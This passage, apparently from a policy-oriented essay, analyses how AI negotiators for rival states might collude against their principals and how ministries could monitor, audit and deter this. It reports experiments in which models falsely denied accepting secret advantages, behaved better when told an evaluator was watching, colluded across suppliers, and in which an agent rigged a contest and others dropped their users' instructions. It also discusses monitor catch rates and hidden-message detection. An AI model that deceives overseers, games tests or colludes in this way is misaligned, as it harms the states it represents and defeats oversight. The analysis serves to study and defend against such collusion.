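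Huang and colleagues then trained the small models against an opponent that tried to extract secrets. Leakage by Llama 3.1 8B fell from 37 to 6 percent, and its task performance improved slightly. Most of the remaining leaks came from agents that volunteered a supporting fact. Training another small model on mathematics made it better at mathematics but not consistently more loyal, so governments should not assume that a more capable negotiator will be better at keeping secrets.

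But a negotiator could score perfectly on this benchmark, by keeping its state's secrets and believing no false evidence, and still agree to the clause t. Huang and colleagues measure whether an opponent can take something from the client against the agent's will, so their benchmark doesn't cover side deals, which the agent makes willingly.

### Would the principals notice?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who could not approve deals beforehand. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets, and in two of them each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

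On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These were large differences, given a median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Haiku was just a weaker negotiator, and nothing suggests that it favoured the other side. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for what the owners had asked for.

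The owners barely noticed a difference between deals by Opus and deals by Haiku. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the deals 4.05 and 4.06 on average. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. If owners cannot tell a good deal from a poor one for their own bicycle, a legislature may struggle to judge a technical annex. However, the employees had little reason to look closely with only a few dollars at stake, and a legislature has experts.

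Some poor deals happen because an agent doesn't know what its principal wants. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a market in which employees at six offices gave away books through Claude agents. Each agent learned its owner's tastes in a five-minute chat. When agents and owners ranked the same ten books, they agreed on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners. A ministry can brief its agent for far longer than five minutes, but it will not foresee every question that comes up in the talks.

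The agent can also influence the people who are supposed to judge its work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 professional analysts were asked to do a statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86 percent of the time. Because the choice was random, the agent cannot merely have been recommending what the analysts already wanted.

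The study is a reason to worry about a ministry that learns what a treaty means from the AI system that negotiated it, despite two caveats. Many questions in data analysis have more than one reasonable answer, so an analyst who follows the agent's suggestion may do no harm. Treaty reviewers would also be looking for faults, which a busy analyst may not be.

A principal could ask the agent what it had done. Zeng and Rudzicz tried this with the four newer models after they had accepted a secret advantage under neutral wording. Each model decided whether to keep the advantage and was then asked whether it had accepted one. Of 456 answers, 72 were false denials, and in 65 of those cases the model had kept the advantage.

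Almost all the denials came when the questioner could see only the model's own report and couldn't check the record. In those cases, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted unfair tools, the two OpenAI models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also usually denied having accepted fair tools that were open to everyone, so its denials are not a clear sign that it was hiding misconduct. The OpenAI models denied having accepted tools only when the tools were unfair.

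### Agents that settle matters among themselves

In the experiment that most resembles two negotiators with rival principals, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions to rewrite one program, each in a different language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Many sabotaged one another, as Anderson also reports, but 98 percent of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

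In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The agent working in the programming language Rust proposed a test that Rust would probably win, and wrote in its private reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust version won, and the other two agents stopped following their users' instructions.

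This is agency slack, because the agents replaced their instructions with a settlement that no user had approved. It is not a side deal, because the losing agents gained nothing for themselves except an end to the fight, and the Rust agent got its user what that user had asked for. Its scheming over the test was a form of loyalty. The losing agents' users might even have agreed to a contest if asked, since the alternative was a program that kept changing language.

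An agent that discovered collusion might not report it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents tricked a test's scorer, and Anderson notes that there is so far no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. Those agents had no rival principals and may have had no obvious person to tell, so a negotiator that can contact its ministry directly might behave differently.

Copies of one model tend to behave alike, but this does not always help them cooperate, so they are not necessarily the main danger. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all betrayed their partners at the same time, which reduced everyone's rewards. According to the evidential argument for trusting a copy, they should have cooperated.

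Different models can also collude. The pairs that profited included Mistral-7B with Llama 3.1 8B in Liar's Bar and Mistral-7B with Qwen2.5-7B in Cleanup. These three models come from companies in France, the United States and China, so requiring rival states to use different suppliers would not have prevented those alliances.

None of these experiments gives identical and mixed pairs of models the same incentive to collude and compares the results. Anthropic's office market compared pairings, but only on price. The average price was $18.63 when Opus represented both sides and $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku. Mixing models in that market moved money from one principal to another, whereas a side deal between agents hurts both principals. Researchers who compare pairings therefore have to separate the effects of unequal skill from those of collusion.

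### Games, prompts and suspicion of a test

Some features of these experiments probably exaggerate how willing models are to collude. Liar's Bar rewards bluffing, so a model may treat a secret alliance as part of the game, and no real person loses anything. The same model might refuse to help deceive a government about an arms treaty, just as people who lie at poker may be honest at work.

Zeng and Rudzicz also gave the models a ready-made way to collude and told them it came from the game's designer. When they removed this attribution, Qwen2.5-7B stopped accepting the private line altogether, and GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100 to 52 percent. Most of the other models' rates hardly changed. Some models, then, accepted the offer partly because it seemed to come from whoever was in charge. An AI negotiating a treaty would have to think of the side deal itself or hear it from a rival's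 system, which has no such authority.

Experiments may also hide the problem, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Zeng and Rudzicz told the four newer models in some trials that an outside evaluator could see whether they accepted, and in others that the evaluator could not. Claude Sonnet 5 had accepted every private line offered in neutral wording when nobody mentioned an evaluator. It refused all of them when told about an evaluator, even one who could not see its choice.

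When nobody mentioned an evaluator, Claude Opus 5 always accepted a private line described as unfair. It accepted 20 percent of the time when told an evaluator could see its choice and 64 percent when told the evaluator could not, though these rates varied widely between versions of the prompt. The two OpenAI models accepted every neutral offer in all conditions, but when told the evaluator could see their choice, they accepted fewer hints described as unfair: GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 68 to 36 percent and GPT-5.5's from 28 to 2 percent. A model may therefore ignore an observer when given one offer but respond to an observer when given another, so a single test cannot show how a government's negotiator would behave when it thinks nobody is watching.

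This difficulty may be growing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

The results also become outdated quickly. GPT-4.1 accepted every unfair private line, whereas GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 10 percent or fewer. Both newer models accepted every neutral one, however, so their lower acceptance of unfair lines does not show that OpenAI has nearly solved the problem. These newer models already have successors, and the Claude cartels that vanished after a change in training are another reason not to assume that one version's behaviour will carry over to the next.

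### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests a side deal directly, because none combines two principals with opposed interests, an agent for each, a gain that only the agents share, and approval by the principals.

| Experiment | Who loses if the agents misbehave? | Rival principals? | Approval of the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar and Cleanup | Other players | No | No |
| Price-setting | Customers | No | No |
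| Bargaining against a script | The agent's own client | Only one side has an agent under test | The client approves some offers |
| Office marketplace | The owner with the weaker agent | Yes | No |
| Rewriting a program | Users whose instructions the agents drop | Yes | No |

To fill the gap, an experiment could use the running example. Two AI systems would negotiate a treaty for rival states, with a contested division of 100 units and an annex of perhaps thirty technical terms, including one about future disputes. Each system's instructions would accurately describe its state's interests, including what the state would lose by giving up control over disputes. They would not mention collusion or tell the system to want anything for itself.

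The main comparison would be between two versions of that term: one letting the negotiators send disputes to themselves, and one letting them send disputes to an unrelated AI system at the same cost to both states. If both versions appeared equally often, the cause would probably be carelessness or a general preference for automation. If the term appeared more often when the negotiators themselves would get the job, they would seem to value the role.

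Human reviewers for each state would then read the treaty and their own negotiator's summary, and vote on whether to ratify it. Afterwards the researchers would explain the term and ask the reviewers whether they would strike it out if they could keep everything else. The term would count as a side deal only if both sides would strike it out. The researchers would also check whether each summary had described the term honestly.

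Researchers could tell half of the negotiating pairs that experts would review the annex, and the other half that the reviewers would have an hour and no expert help. A careless system should make the same mistake in both groups, while two systems that knew the term was objectionable would have reason to soften or omit it when they expected experts to read it. The experiment would also test the earlier prediction that negotiators choose t = 0.5 when ratifiers can see the clause and t = 1 when they cannot.

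In further runs, researchers would replace one negotiator with a script that openly proposed the side deal. This would separate the other system's willingness to accept a corrupt offer from its ability to think of one, and show whether it reported the offer to its ministry. Comparing pairs of identical systems, related systems and systems from rival companies would show whether common origins affect collusion, if the researchers matched the systems for negotiating skill.

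The researchers could also estimate each system's loyalty by varying how much the term harmed the states. Suppose a system accepts the term when the harm to its state is 20 units but refuses when it is 40. If the role is worth 10 units to the system, its loyalty weight is between 0.25 and 0.5. Nobody can observe what the role is worth to the system, so the weight would remain uncertain. But a government would still learn something more useful than the weight, which is how much harm its negotiator would accept in exchange for the role.

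Rare side deals would be hard to rule out. If the researchers ran 300 negotiations and found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. Detecting small differences would also take many runs. With 200 negotiations in each group, if a term appeared in 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Running that many negotiations would be cheap, but people would need a long time to read several hundred treaties. The researchers could have AI reviewers read most of them and people read a random sample, but the AI reviewers' loyalty would also be untested.

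The systems might also guess the purpose of the experiment, because real governments seldom ask a new AI system to settle a missile treaty. A more ordinary subject could make this less likely. For example, two companies that share a warehouse could have AI systems draft their agreement on costs and repairs, including a clause about who settles disputes, and have their managers approve it. The stakes would be lower than in arms control, but the principals, their conflicting interests and their approval would all be real.

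## Monitoring and information rules

Even after running its AI system through hundreds of mock negotiations, a ministry has to decide how closely to monitor the real one. It needs to catch only enough side deals that a negotiator does better by staying honest.

### How much detection is enough

Let g be a negotiator's gain from a side deal compared with an honest treaty. Let p be the chance that someone discovers the deal before it takes effect, and F the penalty, which is what the negotiator then loses by its own valuation. The deal is worth (1 − p)g − pF on average, so it does not pay if

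p ≥ g/(g + F).

In the running example, a negotiator with a loyalty weight of 0.1 gains 6 from hiding the clause at t = 1. If the penalty is 14, a detection probability of 0.3 is enough to deter it. If the penalty is 5, the probability has to be about 0.55. With no penalty, only certain detection removes the gain.

The formula assumes that the governments respond to a discovery by deleting the clause and keeping the honest treaty. If they abandon the treaty instead, each state drops from 50 to 30, which a negotiator with α = 0.1 counts as a further loss of 2. With a penalty of 14, that lowers the threshold from 0.3 to about 0.27, a small improvement for which each state gives up 20 units. (The earlier figure of 0.375, which needed no penalty, only made negotiators switch to a smaller visible clause.)

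Two governments can share the work of finding the clause. If each has a 17 percent chance of finding it and they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 31 percent. But the government that finds it has to tell the other, or the other's negotiator escapes the penalty.

Negotiators can also make the clause smaller, so a monitor that deters the worst side deals may only lead them to choose lesser ones. If a clause of size t has a 0.3t chance of discovery and the penalty is 14, the full clause (t = 1) is worth nothing to a negotiator. A clause of size 0.5 has a 15 percent chance of discovery and is worth 0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 14, or 0.45. The negotiators therefore choose that one, and each state probably loses 20 units. To make every size unprofitable, the chance of discovering the full clause would have to be about 43 percent.

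### False alarms

Suppose one treaty in 1,000 contains a hidden term, and an audit flags 90 percent of those treaties and 1 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 treaties, 100 have a hidden term, and the audit flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged treaties, or about 8 percent, have a hidden term.

A ministry that dropped every treaty that set off an alarm would do more harm than good. A state gains 20 units by dropping a treaty with a hidden clause, because it gets 30 instead of 10, and loses 20 by dropping a treaty without one. The ministry would drop 999 treaties without a hidden clause for every 90 with one, so the losses would be about eleven times the gains. An alarm is a reason to have people read the clause closely, which would lose the state much less than dropping the treaty.

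A second audit of the same quality can help a great deal, depending on how the ministry combines the two.

| Rule | Hidden terms caught | Honest treaties wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Alarm if either audit objects | 99% | 2% | 5% |
| Alarm only if both object | 81% | 0.01% | 89% |

These figures hold only if the two audits make independent mistakes. If the second audit repeated half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both reviewers ran on the same model and misread the same clumsy drafting, only about 14 percent of the alarms raised by both audits would be correct.

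Deterring collusion takes much less accuracy than proving it. If the threshold is 0.3, two audits that each catch 60 percent of hidden terms are enough even if the ministry acts only when both object, because both catch the same term 36 percent of the time.

The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and the share of alarms that are right depends heavily on it. If one treaty in ten had a hidden term, 91 percent of the single audit's alarms would be right. When a ministry's monitoring deters side deals, a larger share of the alarms are false, and officials may start to ignore them even though the monitoring works.

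Catching 90 percent is also optimistic by current standards. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of AI agents in which some members secretly tried to steer the vote. With false alarms held to 1 percent, a monitor that knew every member's public position caught 5 percent of attempts before the vote. A classifier that read the models' internal activity and was trained on agents' own decisions to collude or refuse caught 45 percent. For a negotiator that gains 6 from colluding, a 45 percent catch rate is enough to deter it with a penalty of 14 but not with a penalty of 5. At a 5 percent catch rate, the penalty would have to be 114.

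A detector's false-alarm rate depends on which honest agents researchers test it on. When Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt one published detector, it flagged 88 percent of colluders, but also 85 percent of agents that were told to collude and refused. A detector like this might flag a negotiator that turned down a corrupt offer about as often as one that accepted it.

### What a monitor can watch

Monitors can start with the transcript of the talks, which would expose two systems that openly discussed colluding. But agents' messages and actions can differ. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of AI agents cooperative tasks, such as arranging patient transfers between hospitals, and opened a secret channel between some of them. Most of the models tested showed some collusion without being told to collude. In other trials, agents told to pursue a separate goal planned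 to collude in their messages but then often chose innocent actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They conclude that monitoring messages or actions alone is not enough.

Negotiators might also hide a message in the wording of ordinary sentences. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) proposes a test that compares how strongly the partner and an outsider put in its place respond to the speaker's choice of words. A ministry could adapt this test without the rival's help, because its own negotiator is one of the listeners. X's ministry would give Y's messages to its negotiator and to a stand-in with the same instructions, then reword the messages without changing their meaning. If the rewording changed the negotiator's behaviour but not the stand-in's, the original words probably carried information beyond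 their ordinary meaning. The test targets secret codes, so it would miss two systems that wanted the same clause and had no need to discuss it.

Many AI systems also write out their reasoning before they act, but that record may be incomplete or misleading, so a ministry should not rely on it alone.

A second approach is to simulate how the treaty would work rather than examine the talks. Analysts could invent a thousand future disputes, have people or unrelated AI systems play the two governments, and see how each dispute ends. If every dispute ends with a ruling by the two negotiators, that would be a reason to investigate. Analysts could also delete one clause at a time and run the simulation again. A clause whose removal leaves both states better off fits the definition of a side deal, whether or not the negotiators discussed it.

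A simulation can reveal only the harms that its invented events trigger. If a clause does harm in one dispute out of 500, a simulation of 100 disputes has an 18 percent chance of including one where it does, and a simulation of 1,000 has an 86 percent chance. A harmful effect may also need two clauses to work together. For an annex with 400 clauses, testing the deletion of each clause takes 400 runs, but testing the deletion of each pair takes 79,800. A computer could do this, though people would have to check whatever it flagged. The results would not show whether the drafters were disloyal or careless, which matters for setting the penalty but not for deciding whether to delete the clause.

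The third approach compares the treaty with a benchmark. Each government states how much it values every issue, and a program calculates a deal that serves both well. Nakamura and colleagues measure collusion this way, as the drop in the group's joint reward from a reference outcome. Their reference is what the agents achieve when they work normally, because even honest agents seldom find the best possible solution.

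In the running example, the honest treaty is worth 100 to the two states together, and the treaty with the hidden clause is worth 20. If X's negotiator had bargained badly and got 43 units to Y's 57, the total would still be 100. A lower total therefore suggests collusion or shared carelessness. A lopsided division suggests that one negotiator bargained weakly, leaked information or was bribed by the other state. But a benchmark can only detect losses on issues the governments assigned a value to. If neither government had assigned a value to control over disputes, the treaty with the hidden clause would score 100.

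| Side deal | Transcript | Simulation | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators openly agree on a harmful clause | Reveals it | Reveals it if the events trigger the clause | Reveals it if the states priced the issue |
| They agree on the clause in code | Needs a further test | As above | As above |
| Both favour the clause and never discuss it | Misses it | As above | As above |
| They agree to help each other later, outside the treaty | Reveals it only if they say so | Misses it | Misses it |

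If two systems tacitly help each other after the treaty is in force, a single negotiation may leave no evidence. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, point out that tacit collusion shows up in patterns of outcomes, not in messages. They suggest that organisations whose agents interact could agree to pool their monitoring data. For two rival states, that might mean keeping a shared list of how every dispute ended. If the two systems always ruled in ways that gave them more work, the pattern would be easier to see across twenty rulings than in one.

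### Open and closed doors

A government may be worse off if it watches everything its negotiator does. In the standard economic model of an agent whose effort the principal cannot see, more information about the agent never hurts the principal, but *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) finds an exception for agents who want to look competent. Prat distinguishes between watching what an agent does and watching the results.

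His example is easy to apply to a negotiation. Suppose a rival often threatens to walk out, and half of these threats are bluffs. Half of all negotiators are skilled, but neither they nor their ministries know which half. A skilled negotiator recognises every bluff but is right only half the time when the threat is real. An unskilled one is right half the time in both cases. A negotiator who thinks a threat is a bluff therefore has a three in five chance of being skilled, compared with one in three for a negotiator who thinks it is real.

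If the ministry sees each decision, a negotiator who wants to look skilled will treat every threat as a bluff, and will be right half the time. If the ministry sees only whether the decision turned out well, the negotiator does best by following his own judgement, and is right five times out of eight. The ministry also learns more about his skill, because his record now reflects his judgement.

An AI system trained to impress reviewers could have the same motive. But Prat's agent is loyal enough to want good results when it is judged only on results. A colluding negotiator would benefit if its ministry looked only at results, especially if the ministry could not interpret them.

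Prat also finds that openness about results and openness about conduct complement each other. When a principal can see results clearly, the agent's fear of visible failure discourages him from posing, so the principal can watch his conduct as well. Prat concludes that a principal should not reveal an agent's actions before their consequences are known, and notes that more than thirty countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. A treaty's consequences may take ten years to appear, which is too long to wait, but simulation could give the ministry an estimate of them before it judges the negotiator's moves.

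Other models compare open doors, where the principals can follow the bargaining, with closed doors, where they see only the final agreement. In Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), representatives who bargain in public have a reason to posture as uncompromising, which makes a breakdown more likely. Fingleton and Raith (2005) model two agents who each want their principal to think them good at judging what the other side will accept. An earlier version of their paper, *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, reports that open doors make less skilled agents bargain more aggressively to hide their lack of skill. A ministry that followed the talks live might therefore see a lot of hard bargaining without learning much about whether its negotiator is loyal.

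Openness can also strengthen a negotiator. Perry and Samuelson (1994), in *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, study an agent whose constituents must approve the final agreement and, if the doors are open, can also end the talks after a rejected offer. The counterpart may gain by refusing an offer, because the constituents learn from the refusal, but it risks ending the talks. This risk outweighs the gain, so the counterpart refuses less often and the constituents' agent can demand more. A ministry that reads drafts as they appear can similarly stop the talks over a suspicious clause, long before the final vote.

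Some evidence from human bargaining suggests that private channels matter. In a laboratory experiment reported in Agranov and Tergiman's *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, people who had to compete for favours used private messages to strike backroom deals. When the researchers made all communication public, competition fell and the outcomes became more equal. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, argues that private consultations let two states settle at the expense of others. In both settings outsiders bore the losses from the deal, so neither study examines agents who betray the parties they represent.

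The models support a compromise in which the ministry records everything, reads drafts for harmful clauses during the talks, and waits until the text is final before judging its negotiator's tactics. But Prat points out that the ministry will be tempted to look sooner. Once a negotiator has made its moves, the ministry always learns something useful by examining them, so its promise to wait is hard to believe unless somebody else holds the record.

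### What the records give away

The records that could expose a side deal also contain a state's secrets, the most valuable of which is its fallback position. If Y's government learns that X gets only 30 without a treaty and would accept anything above that, it can hold out for nearly 70 of the 100 units. X then gets about 20 less than it would from an equal division.

An audit is worth that risk only if a side deal is likely enough. Suppose reading X's records catches 90 percent of hidden clauses, each of which would reduce X's payoff by 40 units. If one treaty in 1,000 has such a clause, the audit is worth 0.036 units per treaty, and X should refuse it if the chance of a leak is above 0.18 percent. If one treaty in ten has such a clause, the audit is worth 3.6 units, and the threshold rises to 18 percent. These figures leave out deterrence, which adds to an audit's value.

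A ministry can estimate the value of one of its secrets by running the same mock negotiation with and without a sentence that reveals it. Liu's benchmark, *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, measures the value of disclosures this way. Comparing copies of the messages between the two systems adds little risk, because both governments can already read them and the comparison reveals almost nothing new. The sensitive material is each system's instructions and private notes.

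Delayed release protects these secrets until they matter less. A government might give its legislature the full negotiating record after the text is final but before the ratification vote, when the rival can no longer use it to demand better terms. Disclosure laws such as the Case-Zablocki Act mostly cover the agreement itself, not this record. If the legislature then rejects the treaty, the rival may start the next round knowing some of the secrets. Waiting until years after ratification protects the secrets better but does much less to prevent side deals, because by then the clause has taken effect and the negotiators have collected at least part of their gain.

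Logs could be sealed and opened only after a trigger, such as an alarm from a simulation or selection by lottery. Each ministry would store its complete record and give the other a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. If a careful reading catches 90 percent of side deals, opening one log in three at random gives the detection probability of 0.3 needed with a penalty of 14. With a penalty of 5, the ministries would have to open about six in ten. Sealing keeps most secrets from reviewers, but a harmful understanding between negotiators may go undetected in a log that nobody opens.

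A jointly trusted auditor could read both sets of instructions, calculate the benchmark deal from both states' real interests, and report only which clauses both would want to delete. Neither ministry can do this alone, and neither state would see the other's fallback position. But the auditor would know both positions, which would make it the best target for spies from either country. A corrupt AI auditor would also be a very useful third partner in a side deal.

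Rivals may not be able to agree on such an auditor. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which the United States and China would halt the most dangerous AI development. Because the two countries distrust each other, the draft lets each verify compliance by its own means, though they concede that verification could leak sensitive information. Two states could similarly each audit their own negotiator's records and tell the other only which clauses had raised an alarm. This would keep more information secret than a joint auditor would, but each audit would cover only half of the private evidence.

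### What the negotiators should know

A secret audit programme may catch a side deal but cannot deter one, because deterrence depends on what the negotiators expect. Some of the models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested behaved better when told about an evaluator. A ministry should therefore tell its system that audits happen and roughly how often, but not when. If auditors examine 6 days out of 20, the negotiators face a 30 percent risk that the day of their deal is audited, unless they can tell which days those are and make the deal on one of the other 14.

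The simplest way to keep the dates secret is to choose them by lottery after the talks end. The logs will still be available, and there will be no schedule to leak before then.

Ministries can also limit what each system knows about the negotiation. If X's negotiator has authority to go down to 45 units and must ask a human before going lower, it cannot reveal that X would accept 30, because it has never been told. A state could also use separate systems for separate chapters, such as missiles and disputes, and allow no contact between them. This would have blocked the earlier deal in which X's negotiator gave up 7 units of the open division in return for its counterpart's support for the clause. It would also block honest exchanges, such as a concession on missiles for better inspections, unless officials arranged them themselves.

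Separate briefings can stop leaks and also make collusion harder to arrange. Ortner and Chassang (2018), in *Making Corruption Harder*, show that two would-be colluders have more trouble striking a bargain if one does not know how much the other stands to lose. They model an agency that sends inspectors to investigate possible crimes and worries that offenders will bribe the inspectors.

Suppose a factory gains 10 by dumping waste, and prosecution would cost it 20. An inspector who has seen the waste can destroy the evidence in return for a bribe. Her agency detects the bribe half the time and then withholds her wage. If every inspector earns 20, each expects to lose 10 by taking a bribe. The factory would have to pay at least 10, its whole gain from dumping, so it does not dump.

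The agency can get the same result for half the money by paying half of its inspectors 20 and the other half nothing, as long as the factory cannot tell them apart. A bribe large enough that every inspector would accept it still costs the factory its whole gain. If the factory offers a token bribe, only the unpaid inspectors accept. The paid ones report the factory, so its average payoff is 10 − 0.5 × 20, or zero. If the agency uses more wage levels, the average wage can fall to about 6. Ortner and Chassang compare this to a New York police operation in which officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

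AI negotiators do not earn wages, but the argument holds equally well if the agency varies how closely it watches each inspector. Suppose X's negotiator would gain 6 from the clause and lose 14 if Y's negotiator exposed its offer. Y's ministry watches three in ten of its systems so closely that they would demand a payment of 6 to take part and report any lower offer. The rest would take part for nothing. X's negotiator can offer 6, which leaves it with no gain, or risk offering nothing, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 14, which is also zero. Close scrutiny of three systems in ten therefore deters it as well as close scrutiny of all ten.

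This works only if Y's negotiator knows how closely its own ministry is watching and X's negotiator does not. If neither knows, both can plan around the average level of scrutiny, and they no longer act on different information. Keeping audit dates from both systems therefore solves a different problem from keeping the level of scrutiny from only one. A ministry may want to do both, by telling its own system whether scrutiny is light or heavy but not when the audits will take place.

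Ortner and Chassang assume that an inspector cannot prove what she earns. Her word alone is weak evidence, since a poorly paid inspector would gain by posing as a well-paid one and asking for a larger bribe. An AI negotiator, however, may be able to remove this doubt by showing its partner its actual instructions. The ministry should therefore keep the level of scrutiny out of anything its system could show the other side in a form they can verify.

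Varying the scrutiny can also backfire. Inspectors differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, which offenders cannot observe either, so offenders already face some useful uncertainty before the agency adds any. Ortner and Chassang find that equal treatment is better when most inspectors are expensive to bribe, because paying some of them very little makes more of them cheap to bribe. If many are already cheap, varying the incentives helps. A ministry does not know which situation it is in, and it has less experience with AI systems than with inspectors.

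Ortner and Chassang suggest using inspectors' reports to predict whether varying the scrutiny of inspectors would reduce crime. Suppose inspectors report crimes in 1 percent of cases under light scrutiny, 2 percent under moderate scrutiny and 6 percent under heavy scrutiny, and most inspectors are under moderate scrutiny. If offenders behaved as before, an equal mix of light and heavy scrutiny would produce reports in 3.5 percent of cases. That is more than 2 percent, so a small shift towards the mix should reduce crime. The comparison has to hold offenders' behaviour constant. Total reports before and after a reform don't show whether crime rose or fell, because they can move in either direction in both cases.

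No government signs enough arms treaties to collect such figures. It could collect them from mock negotiations, though a system may behave differently in a rehearsal. It would also need to take care in acting on real reports. Chassang and Padró i Miquel warn that if a principal steps in only when an informant speaks up, the guilty party can work out who informed and retaliate. Random audits help with this too. If the government sometimes reopens a clause that nobody has reported, a negotiator that loses its side deal cannot be sure that its partner reported it.

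## Rewards, penalties and rival reviewers that break a side deal

If a negotiator gains 6 from a side deal that stays hidden and loses 5 from one that is discovered, audits have to catch about 55 percent of such deals to deter them. A ministry whose audits catch only 30 percent could make up the difference by paying one negotiator to expose the other. But the other negotiator can pay for silence, so the ministry has to offer more than the bribe.

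### Outbidding a bribe

The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of this problem in 1986. A principal hires an agent to do some work and a supervisor to report on it. The agent profits from keeping a secret, such as how cheaply it can produce, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof of that secret. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it, so the agent may bribe him to say he found nothing.

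*Collusion et information asymétrique* (Laffont, 1997) explains that the principal can prevent bribery by paying the supervisor more for the proof than any bribe would be worth to him. Suppose the secret is worth 10 to the agent, and half the value of a bribe is lost because secret payments are risky and awkward. The bribe is then worth at most 5 to the supervisor, so a reward slightly above 5 keeps him honest. If nothing were lost, the reward would have to exceed 10, and the principal would pay out everything it gained from learning the secret. Laffont concludes that the principal can raise the reward, reduce what the agent has to hide, or make secret payments less efficient.

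A contract is collusion-proof if the people under it cannot gain from a secret bargain. Tirole showed that, in his model, a principal loses nothing by choosing only among such contracts. If the principal can predict which bribe the supervisor would take, it can write a contract that openly gives everyone what they would have had after the bribe, so they have nothing to gain from a secret deal.

The result is less useful when the principal does not know which agents are honest. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, study auditors who may be honest or dishonest. To deter the dishonest ones, the principal has to reward the honest ones too. Suppose one auditor in ten would take a bribe, each bribe costs the principal 10, and deterrence requires a reward of 5 for every auditor who finds proof. Tolerating bribes costs 1 on average and preventing them costs 5,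 so the principal should tolerate them. For a treaty, prevention may be the better choice. Each state loses 40 from a hidden clause, so a one-in-ten chance of one means an average loss of 4, and a government might give up very little to provide a reward that its AI system values highly.

### What colluders hide from each other

The supervisor and agent in Tirole's model know everything relevant about each other. Colluders who keep secrets from each other find it harder to agree, because each can exaggerate what it needs to take part. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) models two such agents bargaining. In this model, the principal can prevent collusion without losing anything if knowing one agent's secret doesn't help predict the other's.

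In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) study agents whose secrets tend to match, as when two factories face similar costs. A principal could question each agent separately and penalise answers that differ. If the agents could not collude, even a slight correlation would in theory let the principal take all the profit they make from their secrets. Laffont calls this a paradox, because agents would be easiest to exploit when they knew each other best. The paradox disappears once the agents can agree on their answers, because preventing collusion reduces the principal's gains.

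These models assume two agents with only two possible secrets each. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) offers a more general method and illustrates it with a buyer and two suppliers. Each supplier's cost lies between 0 and 1. In an ordinary auction, where the lower bidder wins and receives the higher bid, the buyer pays two thirds on average. If the suppliers collude, the buyer pays 1. Under Che and Kim's method, the buyer always pays two thirds to the losing bidder, who must then pay the winner its bid to do the job. The buyer's cost is fixed, so the suppliers cannot gain at its expense.

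A government cannot easily copy this method. It would need two negotiators that guaranteed each state a treaty worth 50 and made up any shortfall themselves, but AI systems own nothing to pay with. The method also fails when there are exactly two agents and their secrets are correlated, as may well be the case for two negotiators built on related models.

These results give governments another reason, besides Ortner and Chassang's, to keep their negotiators ignorant of each other's instructions.

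### How large a bounty

In the running example, each negotiator gains 6 if the hidden clause goes undetected and loses 5 if an audit finds it, which happens with probability 0.3. Staying silent is therefore worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.7 to each. Suppose a negotiator that reports the clause with proof receives a bounty, R, and escapes the penalty. The governments then delete the clause, and the partner loses 5.

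If the negotiators had no way to pay each other, any bounty above 2.7 would lead one of them to report the deal. But a report would cut the partner's payoff from 2.7 to −5, so the partner would pay up to 7.7 to prevent it. Only a share k of that payment reaches the recipient, so the bounty has to exceed 2.7 + 7.7k.

The reward R can also be too large. The two negotiators could insert a harmful clause just so that one of them can report it. The reporter would collect R and send its partner 5/k to make up for the partner's penalty of 5. The two therefore gain from staging a report if R is above 5/k.

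| Transfer efficiency k | Bounty needed to break silence | Bounty above which staged reports pay |
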